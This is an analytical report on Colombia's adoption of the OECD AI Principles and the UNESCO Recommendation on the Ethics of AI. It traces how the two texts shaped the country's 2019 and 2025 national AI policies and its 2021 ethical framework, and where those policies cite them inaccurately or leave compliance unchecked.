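# Colombia's adherence to the OECD AI Principles and the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

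## The two recommendations and how Colombia accepted them

Colombia has accepted two international recommendations on artificial intelligence (AI). The first comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which 38 mostly high-income countries compare and coordinate their policies. Its governing Council adopted the OECD Recommendation on AI on 22 May 2019, and officials usually call the contents the OECD AI Principles. The second is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted on 23 November 2021. Both are legally non-binding and set out how governments, companies and others should develop and use AI.

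Colombia's government adhered to the OECD AI Principles by its own act, eleven months before the country became an OECD member. UNESCO's General Conference adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI for all member states at once, including Colombia, so no separate act by the government was required.

### The OECD text and its revision

The OECD Recommendation is short, with an operative part of about five pages. Half of it consists of five principles for "AI actors", meaning the organisations and individuals that play an active role in an AI system's life, from design to retirement. In the original wording, which the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) preserves, they are:

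- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: people should steer AI towards outcomes that benefit people and the planet, such as smaller inequalities.
- Human-centred values and fairness: AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and put safeguards in place, such as a capacity for human determination.
- Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone whom its output harms should be able to challenge it.
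- Robustness, security and safety: a system should function properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and its makers should be able to trace the data and decisions behind it.
- Accountability: AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems, each according to its role.

The other half consists of five recommendations to governments. They should invest in AI research and development, foster a digital ecosystem (infrastructure, and mechanisms for sharing data and knowledge), shape policy so that developers can test systems under controlled conditions, prepare workers for changes in the labour market, and cooperate internationally. Throughout, they should pay special attention to small and medium-sized enterprises. Much of the phrasing is loose. Governments "should consider" long-term public investment, for instance, and should promote data-sharing "as appropriate".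 It would be hard to show whether a state had followed such clauses.

The Council has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it replaced the definition of an AI system. The old definition covered machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. The new definition allows the objectives to be implicit and includes "content" among the outputs, so it covers generative AI such as chatbots and image generators.

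The broader revision followed on 3 May 2024. The current edition of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) keeps the structure of five principles and five recommendations but changes the content under several headings. The title of the second principle keeps fairness, replaces "human-centred values" with the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and adds privacy. The principle also now includes action against misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies. Under the safety principle, there should now be ways to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. The Council moved traceability and risk management from safety to accountability, and expanded the list of risks there to include labour and intellectual property rights. It also added an explicit mention of environmental sustainability and, among the recommendations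 to governments, a call for jurisdictions to make their AI rules interoperable.

These changes did not overturn the 2019 text. Colombia's digital policy of 2019 (CONPES 3975) and its ethical framework of 2021 both predate them, so it is fairer to compare those two documents with the original wording.

### What UNESCO covers and the OECD does not

UNESCO's text is much longer, at 141 numbered paragraphs. The Spanish edition, UNESCO's *Recomendación sobre la ética de la inteligencia artificial* (2022), begins with four values: human rights and dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusion; and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles put these values into more practical terms. Three closely match the OECD's: safety and security, transparency and explainability, and responsibility and accountability. Fairness and non-discrimination, privacy, sustainability and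 human oversight also have counterparts in the OECD text, though not always under separate headings. The remaining three are proportionality, public awareness and literacy, and governance that involves many stakeholders and adapts over time.

Some of UNESCO's principles set limits that the OECD text does not. Under these principles, nobody should use AI systems for social scoring (rating people by their behaviour) or mass surveillance. They also state that people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI, and that states should not give AI systems legal personality.

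The UNESCO Recommendation differs most from the OECD Principles in its eleven policy areas, which take up most of the document. They are ethical impact assessment, governance, data policy, development and international cooperation, environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health and social well-being. The OECD also has material on many of these subjects, but three of them show how much the two texts differ.

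The 2019 OECD text has a phrase about protecting natural environments, and the 2024 revision added a mention of sustainability. UNESCO recommends that states and companies assess the carbon footprint and energy use of AI systems and the effects of extracting raw materials for them. It also recommends that they not use AI where the environmental damage would be disproportionate.

The OECD text mentions gender only once, in a list of inequalities to reduce, while UNESCO devotes seven paragraphs to it. Under its Recommendation, member states should set aside public money for gender-related schemes, include a gender action plan in their national digital policies, and ensure that AI systems do not reproduce stereotypes.

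The OECD's principles and recommendations do not address culture. UNESCO encourages states to use AI to preserve endangered and indigenous languages, and to examine how automatic translation and voice assistants affect the nuances of human expression. It also wants recommendation algorithms to make local content easier to find. The difference is partly because culture is one of UNESCO's fields of competence, while the OECD's is economic policy. A government can therefore follow the OECD text faithfully without acting on a good part of UNESCO's.

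### What a recommendation commits a state to

In both organisations, a "recommendation" is a specific kind of legal instrument. The OECD Council issues its recommendations under Article 5(b) of the OECD's founding Convention of 1960. They are not binding, unlike the Council's "decisions", which bind every member that does not abstain. The notes to the original edition of the AI recommendation state that practice gives recommendations "great moral force", and that the OECD expects states to do their utmost to implement them in full. Members that do not intend to do so usually abstain when the Council votes. The notes to the current edition are milder, describing a recommendation as a political commitment and stating that adherents will "do their best".

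An "adherent" is any state that has accepted the recommendation, whether or not it belongs to the OECD. The recommendation does not require adherents to file reports. Instead, the OECD's Digital Policy Committee had to report to the Council within five years of the adoption. Under the revised text, it must report again by May 2029 and at least every ten years after that.

The committee relies mainly on a survey of governments, according to the *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2024). Twice a year the OECD invites contact points in some 70 jurisdictions to describe their AI policies, including details such as budgets and target groups, and it publishes the answers in a database. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives, of which the European Union and the 46 states then adhering had reported 850. Because governments describe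 their own work, the database is better evidence that policies exist than that they have had any effect.

UNESCO makes recommendations under Article IV, paragraph 4, of its Constitution, and the *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites that paragraph as its basis. The article distinguishes recommendations from conventions, which are treaties that states may ratify. The draft's operative clause recommends that member states apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis", through laws or other measures that fit their constitutional practice.

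According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021), the word "voluntary" was a late addition proposed by Russia. Several states thought it redundant but accepted it. The text's weak legal status then helped keep the wording strong. When Russia and Iran wanted the paragraph on open data to mention domestic legislation, a large majority refused, partly because the text was non-binding. Delegates gave a similar reason for not diluting the passage on the role of business. The non-binding status may help to explain how so many governments could agree on such a detailed document.

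A UNESCO recommendation still has some consequences. UNESCO's Constitution requires member states to submit each one to their competent authorities within a year and to report, when the General Conference asks, on the action they have taken. The Right to Education Initiative's *UNESCO instruments* describes states as "politically and morally obliged" to implement the organisation's recommendations on education, which is close to the OECD's older language.

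The UNESCO Recommendation sets no reporting dates. Under its chapter on monitoring, member states should monitor their own policies credibly and transparently, with methods and support from UNESCO. UNESCO's Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, went further when the text was adopted, saying that UNESCO would ask states "to report regularly on their progress and practices", according to the press release reproduced in Beijing Normal University's *教科文组织会员国通过首份人工智能伦理全球协议*. One of UNESCO's methods is the readiness assessment, which reviews how well prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation and is open only to "interested" states. Colombia's assessment, UNESCO's *Colombia* (2025), appeared four years after the adoption.

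### Paris, May 2019

The OECD Council adopted the AI Principles at the annual meeting of ministers in Paris on 22 and 23 May 2019, whose theme was digital transition and sustainable development. Colombia sent the minister of commerce, industry and tourism, José Manuel Restrepo, the deputy minister for the digital economy, Jehudi Castro Sierra, and the head of the National Planning Department, Gloria Alonso. The government announced Colombia's adherence in a communiqué, *Colombia se adhiere a acuerdo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2019), which gives the day as Wednesday in one place and Thursday in another. The OECD gives the date as 22 May, a Wednesday.

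The communiqué presents the text as a useful framework for future Colombian policy on AI. Castro Sierra added that adhering reaffirmed the government's commitment to making the country a pioneer of the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a popular label for the current wave of digital technologies. As background, the government cited a centre of that name, which had opened in Medellín on 30 April on the initiative of the World Economic Forum. It also cited President Iván Duque's aim of having a public policy on the training, organisations and regulation that such technologies would need. These reasons are mostly about economic ambition. Human rights and democratic values appear only in the summary of the OECD's principles, not among Colombia's own motives.

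Much of that summary is a close translation of the OECD's press release, which AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reprints. The release lists Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania as signing up alongside the OECD's 36 members at the time. It also explains that OECD principles in other fields have shaped national laws without being legally binding. The Colombian communiqué does not include this passage. It states that the countries agreed to respect international standards, but does not mention the standards' legal status.

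As its place in that list of six shows, Colombia was not yet an OECD member when it accepted the AI principles, although it was well on the way to membership. The OECD's chronology of the accession starts in May 2013, when the Council decided to open talks. In March 2014 Colombia submitted a memorandum setting out its position on about 250 OECD legal instruments. After reviews by 23 committees, the members invited Colombia to join in May 2018, and President Juan Manuel Santos signed the accession agreement on 30 May. Ratification took nearly two more years. Colombia became the 37th member on 28 April 2020, as the OECD (2020) announced the same day.

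Colombia adhered on 22 May 2019, after the OECD had invited it to join but before it became a member. The AI Principles cannot have been among the instruments in the 2014 memorandum, because they did not exist yet. The government did not give goodwill as a reason for adhering, though it may have wanted to show some while waiting to complete its accession.

OECD membership changed very little about Colombia's adherence to the AI Principles. Their recommendations apply in the same words to "Members and non-Members" that adhere, so Colombia had the same political commitment before and after it joined. The OECD's lists moved it from non-members to members. The only real gain was a seat on the Council, which Colombia did not have when the Council adopted the text in 2019 but held as a full member when the Council revised it in 2023 and 2024.

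### UNESCO's adoption in 2021

UNESCO's procedure took two years and gave governments several chances to influence the text. The General Conference, in which all member states sit, commissioned the text in November 2019. A group of 24 independent experts wrote a first version in the spring of 2020, revised it after a public consultation, and sent it to governments that September. Forty-eight member states sent comments. Representatives of 102 member states negotiated online in April and June 2021. In between, delegates worked through more than 300 amendments in 12 days of informal consultations.

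The General Conference adopted the resulting text at its 41st session, in Paris. A later UNESCO publication describes it as adopted by all 193 member states, which included Colombia. Individual governments had nothing to sign or ratify afterwards, so the common phrase "Colombia's adherence" is loose when applied to the UNESCO Recommendation. As a non-member of the OECD, Colombia could have declined to adhere to the OECD Principles in 2019. That decision is therefore better evidence of what its government wanted at the time than its participation in a universal adoption.

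### CONPES documents

Neither organisation prescribes the form a state should use to put its recommendation into effect. Colombia usually sets out national policy in a CONPES document, named after the Spanish initials of the National Council for Economic and Social Policy. The President heads this council and ministers sit on it. The National Planning Department (DNP) drafts the documents and monitors them after approval. Each document assigns actions with dates to particular government bodies.

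According to a footnote in a draft from August 2024, the Departamento Nacional de Planeación (DNP)'s *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), the contents are not final and do not commit the government until the council has approved them. Once approved, the document commits the executive, and in practice the ministries and agencies with actions to carry out. The cover of the approved version, CONPES's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), also known as CONPES 4144, lists eight such bodies, from the DNP and the Presidency's administrative department to the ministries of defence, labour and education. The document is not a statute. Congress does not vote on it, and it does not by itself impose duties on companies, courts or citizens.

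## The OECD principles in the 2019 policy and the ethical framework

CONPES approved the *Política Nacional para la Transformación Digital e Inteligencia Artificial* (CONPES 3975) on 8 November 2019, less than six months after Colombia adhered to the OECD AI Principles. Staff at the DNP, the Presidency and the ministry of information technology and communications (MinTIC) drafted the policy. Three of its four objectives concern the uptake of digital technology, digital innovation and skills, and the fourth is to prepare the country for the economic and social changes that AI will bring.

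CONPES 3975 cites the OECD throughout, mostly for definitions and figures on the digital economy. It mentions the OECD's Recommendation on AI in the introduction to its own AI principles, in the diagnosis, in two of the planned actions and in the bibliography, which lists it twice.

### Citations in CONPES 3975

The 2019 policy introduces its own principles with a promise to protect Colombians without regulating excessively, and to foster innovation and trust in AI while respecting human rights and democratic values. It credits the second half of this promise to "OCDE, 2019", a citation that could refer to several entries in the bibliography. But the diagnosis section uses almost the same wording to describe the OECD's AI principles, so there is little doubt that the citation refers to them.

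CONPES 3975 describes AI as a field of computer science that tackles cognitive problems people usually associate with human intelligence. It gives no source for this description and does not use the OECD's definition of an AI system. An official can use the OECD's definition to assess whether a particular program falls under the principles, but a definition of a research field does not help with that.

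Section 4.4 of the policy, on Colombia's lack of preparation for AI, has a subsection on the insufficient implementation of the OECD principles. It states that the country had already adhered to the principles, but that they "no están implementados" (are not implemented), given that the OECD had issued them only in May, five and a half months earlier. It adds that no work was under way on regulation, rules or specific measurements.

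They thought the delay harmed Colombia economically by slowing innovation and keeping the country from enjoying the full benefits of AI. According to an estimate in the same section, those benefits could mean GDP growth of at least 4.5% a year for ten years. They did not mention the people an opaque or biased system might harm, although most of the OECD's five principles exist to protect such people.

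Footnote 38 of the policy lists all five OECD principles, but footnote 39 lists only four of the five recommendations to governments, omitting international co-operation without explanation. This was probably an oversight, since the policy's fourteenth principle calls for constant exchange with the international community, and one of its actions is to set up an advisory council of international experts.

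Action line 13 of the 2019 policy contains twenty actions to create the conditions for AI to develop in Colombia, and the first and last mention the OECD. The first required MinTIC and the Presidency to design an ethical framework for AI systems in the country between January and November 2020, "siguiendo los principios de la OCDE" (following the OECD principles) as well as the policy's own. The framework had to distinguish the ethics of data, the ethics of algorithms and the conduct of the people who develop and deploy the technology. It had to cover at least justice, transparency, freedom, responsibility, inclusion and the role of human rights. MinTIC and the Presidency also had to plan working groups with scientists and academics, and to provide specific mechanisms for complying with each principle.

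Point 6(c) of the formal requests at the end of the policy repeats the order but does not mention the OECD. Point 6(d) names the OECD as the source of a method for surveying the use of digital technology. The requirement that the ethical framework follow the OECD principles does not appear in the requests.

The twentieth action required the DNP, with the Presidency's support, to develop a plan between February and December 2020 for monitoring how Colombia implemented the OECD's recommendations. The action attributed these recommendations to the OECD's "Consejo de Inteligencia Artificial", an AI council that does not exist. The name came from a misreading of the title "Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence". The plan also had to cover standards from other multilateral bodies and from treaties, and to consider Colombia's participation in the OECD AI Policy Observatory, where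 governments present their AI policies. The action set no date for the monitoring itself and did not require the DNP to publish any results.

Several other actions in the group match the OECD's recommendations to governments without citing them. Colciencias, then the state science agency, had to open a permanent line of funding for AI research. The Presidency had to help supervisory bodies create "sandboxes", in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. MinTIC had to draw up guidelines for data trusts, which manage data on behalf of those who supply it and which the OECD text mentions. The labour ministry had to study AI's likely effects on employment. The policy therefore matches the half of the OECD text that concerns governments more closely than the half that concerns AI systems. This overlap does not prove that the drafters borrowed from the OECD, because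 such measures were common in national AI strategies at the time.

### The policy's own fourteen principles

The same is true of the "principles for the development of AI in Colombia", which CONPES 3975 sets out in a long box:

1. Creation of an AI market
2. Priority for innovations that create markets
3. Evidence and impact measurements as a basis for regulation
4. Experiments with regulation
5. Easily accessible data infrastructure
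6. An AI market that generates equity and inclusion
7. An ethical framework for AI, and security
8. Credible commitments that rest on consensus
9. Experiments with policies on talent
10. A strategic role for universities in creating the AI market
11. Attraction of international talent
12. Evidence-based policies on the future of work
13. The state as a facilitator and user of AI
14. Continuous access to the knowledge of the international community

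Colombia's fourteen principles are mostly about how the state can get an AI industry started, while the OECD's five are about how people should build and use AI systems. Seven of the fourteen refer explicitly to a market for AI, and most of the others concern things that such a market needs, such as data, skilled workers and legal certainty for investors. The third requires regulators to show evidence that the state needs to intervene before they restrict the development of AI.

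The policy's sixth and seventh principles overlap most clearly with the OECD's. The sixth calls for AI that improves the lives of poor and vulnerable people and narrows the gap between urban and rural areas, which is close to the OECD's principle of inclusive growth. The seventh covers nearly everything else, listing justice, freedom, non-discrimination, transparency, responsible design, security, privacy and human rights as ethical challenges for the state. It defines none of them and leaves their content to later discussion with companies and academics. Accountability, the OECD's fifth principle, is not on this list, although "responsibility" appears in the order for the ethical framework. At the end of 2019, Colombia had endorsed the OECD's five principles but had not yet worked out what they would require of anyone in the country.

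CONPES 3975 could not mention the UNESCO Recommendation, which had not yet been written. The General Conference session that commissioned the Recommendation opened on 12 November 2019, four days after the policy was approved. UNESCO's absence is therefore not evidence of a preference for the OECD. The DNP's monitoring plan could in theory have included a UNESCO text as a standard from a multilateral body, but the plan was also due before the Recommendation was adopted.

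### The draft of August 2020

The order for an ethical framework first led to a discussion paper, *Marco ético para la inteligencia artificial en Colombia* (Guío Español, 2020), which proposed ten principles and fifteen tools for applying them. CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America, commissioned the paper for the Presidency's office for economic affairs and digital transformation. Armando Guío Español was a consultant to CAF and an affiliate of Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. According to its acknowledgements, the paper does not represent the official opinions of the government or the bank. It is good evidence of what the Presidency was considering in 2020, but not of what it adopted.

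CONPES 3975 had ordered a framework that followed the OECD principles, but Guío Español started from the wider range of AI principles that governments, companies and others had been proposing for years. He argued that Colombia did not need to begin from zero but should not simply copy these principles either. In his view, the country had to choose the ones that met its needs and give them content. He used as his guide a survey that Jessica Fjeld and four colleagues at the Berkman Klein Center had published in January 2020. The survey compared sets of AI principles from around the world and identified common themes, among them privacy, accountability, security, transparency, non-discrimination and human control. Guío Español also used it to describe what each sector cared about most: transparency for governments, the limits of responsibility for companies, and discrimination and human rights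 for civil society.

The draft was written to carry out an order to follow the OECD principles, but oddly it does not cite the OECD Recommendation on AI. It mentions the OECD only twice. One passage names the OECD and the Inter-American Development Bank as bodies that had highlighted the ethical issues in CONPES 3975. In the other, Guío Español says he thought data portability would help Colombia meet the OECD's general privacy principles, a separate and much older text. He does not mention UNESCO, whose experts were still revising the first version of its Recommendation that August. The OECD Recommendation may have had some indirect influence, because Fjeld and her colleagues had included it in their mapping.

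Guío Español did explain each principle at the three levels that CONPES 3975 had prescribed, the ethics of data, of algorithms and of practices. He took this division from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo. For transparency, the ethics of data means disclosing where the data come from and what purpose they serve. The ethics of algorithms means informing people about the criteria behind a system's results and about its false positives and false negatives. Under the ethics of practices, developers should publish their codes of conduct, and state bodies should prefer open-source systems.

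Some of the draft's requirements go further than the OECD's. People would at first keep total control over the decisions of autonomous systems, and Colombia would allow more autonomy only as the technology matured. Designers, developers and those who put a system into use would share responsibility for any damage, unless someone showed that only one of them was responsible. The inclusion principle contains a warning against systems that encourage people to see women as personal assistants at the service of consumers, and a preference for systems without a gender. The OECD text has nothing so specific, and UNESCO's later provisions on gender stereotypes are closer to the draft.

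The fifteen tools range from algorithm audits and data cleaning to ethics courses in schools. One of the more careful proposals, "intelligent explanation", would require a system to explain its decisions only where the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. People don't need an explanation of why a toaster stopped toasting, but society may accept a less accurate credit-scoring system if people can check it for discrimination.

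Guío Español admitted that none of the tools guaranteed success, and he left each organisation free to choose among them. But he wanted two measurements to be compulsory before any deployment: the confusion matrix (a table of a system's correct and incorrect classifications) and the F1 score (a single figure that combines the share of a system's positive results that are correct with the share of true cases it finds). A discussion paper could not make them compulsory, and neither is of much use for systems that do not classify things, such as those that write text.

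### The final version

The Presidency published the final framework in 2021, after the deadline in CONPES 3975 had passed. Two sources give only the year of publication: *Marco ético para la Inteligencia Artificial en Colombia*, a notice by Bogotá's health department (Secretaría Distrital de Salud de Bogotá), and a citation by Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital-rights organisation. Both credit the framework to Guío, Tamayo, Gómez and Mujica.

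In *The Colombian case*, Muñoz, Tamayo and Guio describe how the draft framework became the final version. Tamayo and Guio wrote the framework and Víctor Muñoz had reviewed the draft, so their description is more reliable than their praise. They report that the government held discussion tables with international organisations, NGOs, companies, students and university leaders, and worked the conclusions into the text. At a table for the private sector, regulators could learn which tools might hinder innovation. At another, university representatives pressed for ethics in AI courses.

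The final version has nine principles, because it combines the draft's first two, transparency and explanation. The other eight are privacy, human control, security, responsibility, non-discrimination, inclusion, the precedence of children's rights, and social benefit. All five OECD principles have a counterpart among them:

| OECD principle (2019) | Final framework (2021) | Main difference, going by the wording of the 2020 draft |
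|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Social benefit; inclusion | Lower costs and higher productivity count as social benefits; no mention of the environment |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Privacy; human control; non-discrimination; children's rights | Human control is stricter; the OECD has no separate provision on children |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explanation | No right to challenge a system's output |
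| Robustness, security and safety | Security | Only humans may take decisions that put a person's life or integrity at risk |
| Accountability | Responsibility | Shared responsibility by default, where the OECD assigns it by role |

The framework covers much the same subjects as the OECD Principles, but this does not show that it was based on them. Most sets of AI principles from those years cover similar ground, which made a survey like Fjeld's possible. Muñoz and colleagues attribute the framework to a study of efforts worldwide and to the consultation. They cite the OECD Principles and UNESCO's work elsewhere in their paper, as signs of a global trend towards AI ethics. UNESCO had not finished its work at the time, and they describe it as still "seeking to establish" common ethical foundations with 193 countries.

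The number of tools fell from fifteen to eight. Muñoz and colleagues list the eight as algorithm assessment, data cleaning, intelligent explanation, assessment of legitimacy, management of ethical risks, internal codes of conduct, privacy impact assessments, and a register of algorithms. Assessing legitimacy includes checking that officials can explain a system's procedure and trace who is responsible for each part of it.

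The register was added after the draft and follows the example of Amsterdam and Helsinki, but at national level. Public bodies enter each AI project with a short description, its ethical risks, the measures against those risks and against discrimination, and the contact details of the body in charge. Citizens can then send in questions or concerns. The register comes closest of all the tools to what CONPES 3975 had meant by a specific mechanism, because it gives public bodies a defined task and lets outsiders see whether they have done it.

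### What force the framework had

The framework was not binding. Muñoz and colleagues call it "soft law" and confirm that public bodies faced no sanctions for ignoring its principles or tools. They relied instead on reputation, hoping that bodies whose projects appeared in a public register would compete to look ethical. They also thought that the government could adopt soft law more easily than binding rules and adjust it as the technology changed, and that organisations would be more willing to try AI if they did not fear sanctions. In the draft, Guío Español had advised the government to keep under review whether the principles needed a legal instrument. *La necesidad de un marco ético y legal obligatorio*, a 2023 law article, argues that they needed one.

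The framework's audience seems to have narrowed as well. CONPES 3975 had ordered a framework for AI systems in the country generally, and the draft addressed both the public and private sectors. The Secretaría Distrital de Salud de Bogotá describes the final version as a guide with recommendations for public bodies. Muñoz and colleagues also present it as a guide for the public sector, whose example might later persuade companies to adopt something similar.

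Public bodies in the national executive did have binding instructions on AI, which President Duque issued on 15 March 2021 as Presidential Directive 03. The directive also covers cloud services, digital security and data management. The aims in the preamble to Presidencia de la República's *Directiva Presidencial 3 de 2021* (2021) are lower running costs, faster innovation, trustworthy digital environments, better services and compliance with an article of the law on the national development plan.

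According to Universidad de los Andes' *Guidelines for the Use of Cloud Services, Artificial Intelligence, Digital Security*, a summary in a database of AI policy instruments, the directive requires public bodies to document their decisions, manage risks and ensure transparency in projects that use AI. It also encourages sandboxes and training, and promotes AI for sustainable development and citizens' well-being. It covers every stage of a system's life from planning to evaluation, but not its retirement.

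Universidad de los Andes classifies the directive as mandatory and in force. The directive required ministries and national agencies to follow practices on documentation, risk management and transparency that the OECD's five principles only recommend. It did not place the same duty on Congress, the courts, local governments or private companies.

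## Both recommendations in the 2025 national AI policy

Colombia had accepted both recommendations by the time it replaced its 2019 policy. The ministry of science, technology and innovation, Minciencias, drew on them in a roadmap for the "ethical and sustainable" adoption of AI, which the government launched in February 2024. The roadmap lists both among its foundations and dates them to 2022, which is correct for neither. It takes most of their content from secondary sources. The definition of AI and the OECD's five principles come through fAIr LAC, an Inter-American Development Bank initiative for responsible AI in the region. In that definition, humans set a system's objectives, but the OECD had replaced it three months before the roadmap's launch. UNESCO's four values and several of its principles come from a summary by ANDI, the national business association, which promotes self-regulation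 among its members. Another passage credits eight principles jointly to UNESCO, the United Nations and the OECD, but they are the first eight of UNESCO's ten, in the same order.

Minciencias based its definition of AI ethics on IBM and the Belmont Report, an American document of the 1970s on research with human subjects, rather than on the OECD Principles or the UNESCO Recommendation. It also reproduced 13 recommendations that the OECD and the development bank CAF had made to Latin American governments in 2022. The eighth is to put the OECD principles into practice and set up a national ethical framework. According to the roadmap, the six countries in the region that had adopted the principles were still at an early stage in applying them.

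A year later, on 14 February 2025, CONPES approved the National Artificial Intelligence Policy, CONPES 4144. It deals only with AI, whereas its predecessor, CONPES 3975, covered digital technology in general. The policy has six "strategic axes": ethics and governance; data and infrastructure; research, development and innovation; skills and digital talent; risk mitigation; and the use and adoption of AI. Government bodies are to carry out 106 actions by 2030, at a cost of about 479,273 million pesos. MinTIC and the science ministry lead the work. Ethics now shares one of the six axes with governance, while in CONPES 3975 the ethical framework was one action among many.

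### Where the policy cites the two texts

The two recommendations appear in the background, concepts and diagnosis of CONPES 4144, but not in its actions on ethics and governance:

| Part of the policy | Recommendation | What the mention does |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and governance policies (2.2) | Both | Records Colombia's commitments |
| Inclusion and environment policies (2.6.3) | UNESCO | Supports the finding that Colombia has no programme against AI's environmental harm |
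| Justification (2.8) | OECD | Supports the general case for AI |
| Concepts (3) | Both | Supplies the definitions of an AI system (OECD) and of ethics (UNESCO) |
| Diagnosis of governance (4.1) | Both | Supports the call for a governance model and identifies the principles that nobody verifies |
| Diagnosis of harm to people (4.5.6) | UNESCO | Supports the concern about mental health |
| Actions on ethics and governance (5.3.1) | Neither | – |

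Section 2.2 of the policy gives the correct date for the OECD text, 22 May 2019, and summarises all five recommendations to governments, including the one on international cooperation that CONPES 3975 left out. The passage on UNESCO is less reliable. It describes Colombia as standing out in the region for adhering in November 2021, although every UNESCO member state in the region adopted the text at the same session. Section 3 dates the adoption to 2022, perhaps because UNESCO published its Spanish edition that year. The policy's summary of the UNESCO text covers eight of the eleven policy areas and omits the environment, international cooperation, and communication and information.

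The next paragraph of section 2.2 describes the ethical framework as based on international principles and recommendations, without naming any. UNESCO's Recommendation is unlikely to be among them, because CONPES dates the framework to March 2021, eight months before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation.

### Definitions of an AI system and of ethics

The policy uses the OECD's definition of an AI system, as revised in November 2023, and CONPES credits the OECD for it. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system, or a system of machines and programs, that infers from the information it receives how to generate results that serve explicit or implicit objectives. These results may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they can influence physical or virtual environments.

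The policy's definition differs from the OECD's in two small ways. It adds the phrase about a system of machines and programs, and it omits the OECD's closing sentence, which notes that systems vary in their autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment. Neither change is likely to affect which programs count as AI. Officials now have a working definition, which CONPES 3975 did not give them. But the policy's next sentence, which draws on the Alan Turing Institute, repeats the older idea that AI systems perform tasks that would usually need the power of a human brain.

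The policy takes the definition from the revised OECD text but the principles from the 2019 original. Section 3 lists the principles under their 2019 titles, including the second, "human-centred values and fairness", which the OECD had retitled nine months before the policy was approved. The fifth item combines accountability with "national policies and international cooperation for trustworthy AI", the title of the other half of the Recommendation. This mistake has no practical effect, but it suggests that nobody checked the final list against the original.

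Section 3 also opens with a paraphrase of the OECD Recommendation's preamble on how AI is transforming societies, economic sectors and work. Section 2.8, which sets out the justification for the policy, closely follows the OECD's background notes to the Recommendation and presents AI as a technology that can raise well-being, make the world economy more sustainable and increase productivity.

CONPES adopted UNESCO's definition of ethics almost word for word. Under this definition, ethics is a "systematic normative reflection", based on an evolving framework of values, principles and actions, that can guide societies in dealing responsibly with AI's known and unknown effects. It also gives them a basis for accepting or rejecting AI technologies.

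This passage relies more directly on UNESCO's wording than any other in the policy. Its mention of rejecting AI technologies fits a little awkwardly, because one of the policy's six axes aims to get more public bodies and companies to use AI. The policy's summaries of the Recommendation in sections 2.2 and 3 also leave out UNESCO's limits on social scoring and mass surveillance, so the reader learns that ethics can be a reason to refuse a technology but not which ones UNESCO had in mind.

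### From the diagnosis to the actions

Section 4.1 cites both recommendations in support of a governance model that is open to different groups in society, has some basis in formal rules and can call on high-level experts. According to the section, the main weakness in ethics was that Colombia had accepted principles but had few means of checking whether anyone followed them. A footnote identifies these principles as UNESCO's and the OECD's.

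As evidence, CONPES cites the Global Index on Responsible AI, which ranked Colombia 48th of 138 countries. This is a fairly good position overall, but Colombia compared less well with the world average on capacities and governance. CONPES also cites a 2023 OECD study that highlighted Colombia's formal bodies for coordinating AI policy, but notes that a decree of the same year has since changed their structure and scope. It concludes that the country needs bodies with clear powers to promote and measure compliance.

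The diagnosis partly blames the ethical frameworks, because they do not provide for the capacity to verify compliance. This criticism is reasonable for the OECD's five principles but less so for the UNESCO Recommendation, which has a chapter on monitoring and whose first policy area is ethical impact assessment. Section 2.2 of the policy mentions these assessments in its summary of UNESCO's text, and Colombia could have started from them.

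Action line 1.3 is meant to develop "mechanisms and capacities" for verifying and evaluating how the public and private sectors apply ethical principles. It contains three actions:

- During 2025, the Presidency's administrative department must draw up or adopt rules, ethical guidelines or codes of good practice for national public bodies that develop or use AI.
- Also in 2025, the science ministry must issue recommendations for companies, private academic institutions and private research organisations that do so.
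- Between 2028 and 2030, the DNP must prepare a strategy for involving local and regional governments in evaluating and updating the policy, and for including the ethical guidelines in their development plans.

Each body coordinates with the other two and with MinTIC, and the communications regulator takes part in the first two actions.

These actions would add to the guidance Colombia already had but produce very little verification. None of them requires anyone to audit an AI system, measure its compliance or publish the results, and companies receive only recommendations. The first action could lead to binding rules, but its wording also allows the Presidency to issue a code of good practice instead.

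Line 1.1 comes somewhat closer to what the diagnosis recommended. During 2025, the Presidency must define a governance model with ways to monitor the policy's ethical impact and its effect on fundamental rights. But this monitoring covers the policy as a whole, so a harmful system in a particular ministry could still go unnoticed. Under line 1.2, the science ministry must create a national council of AI experts, also in 2025, to advise the government.

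CONPES 3975 explicitly tied both its ethical framework and its monitoring plan to the OECD. The corresponding actions in the 2025 policy name neither the OECD nor UNESCO. They refer only to "ethical principles" and "best international practices", so readers have to consult the policy's diagnosis to learn which principles the government had accepted. The 2025 policy cites the two recommendations more often than CONPES 3975 cited the OECD's, but gives them a smaller role in its orders on ethics to government bodies.

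### UNESCO's influence beyond the citations

The number of citations is a poor measure of UNESCO's influence. The policy uses the label "Unesco (2021)" both for the Recommendation and for figures on digital skills that cannot come from it. It also cites several other UNESCO publications. In education, for example, CONPES compares the education ministry's curriculum guidelines with UNESCO's 2024 framework of AI skills for teachers and pupils, and concludes that the ministry should incorporate more of the framework. UNESCO clearly influenced the policy on this point, but through technical work published after the Recommendation.

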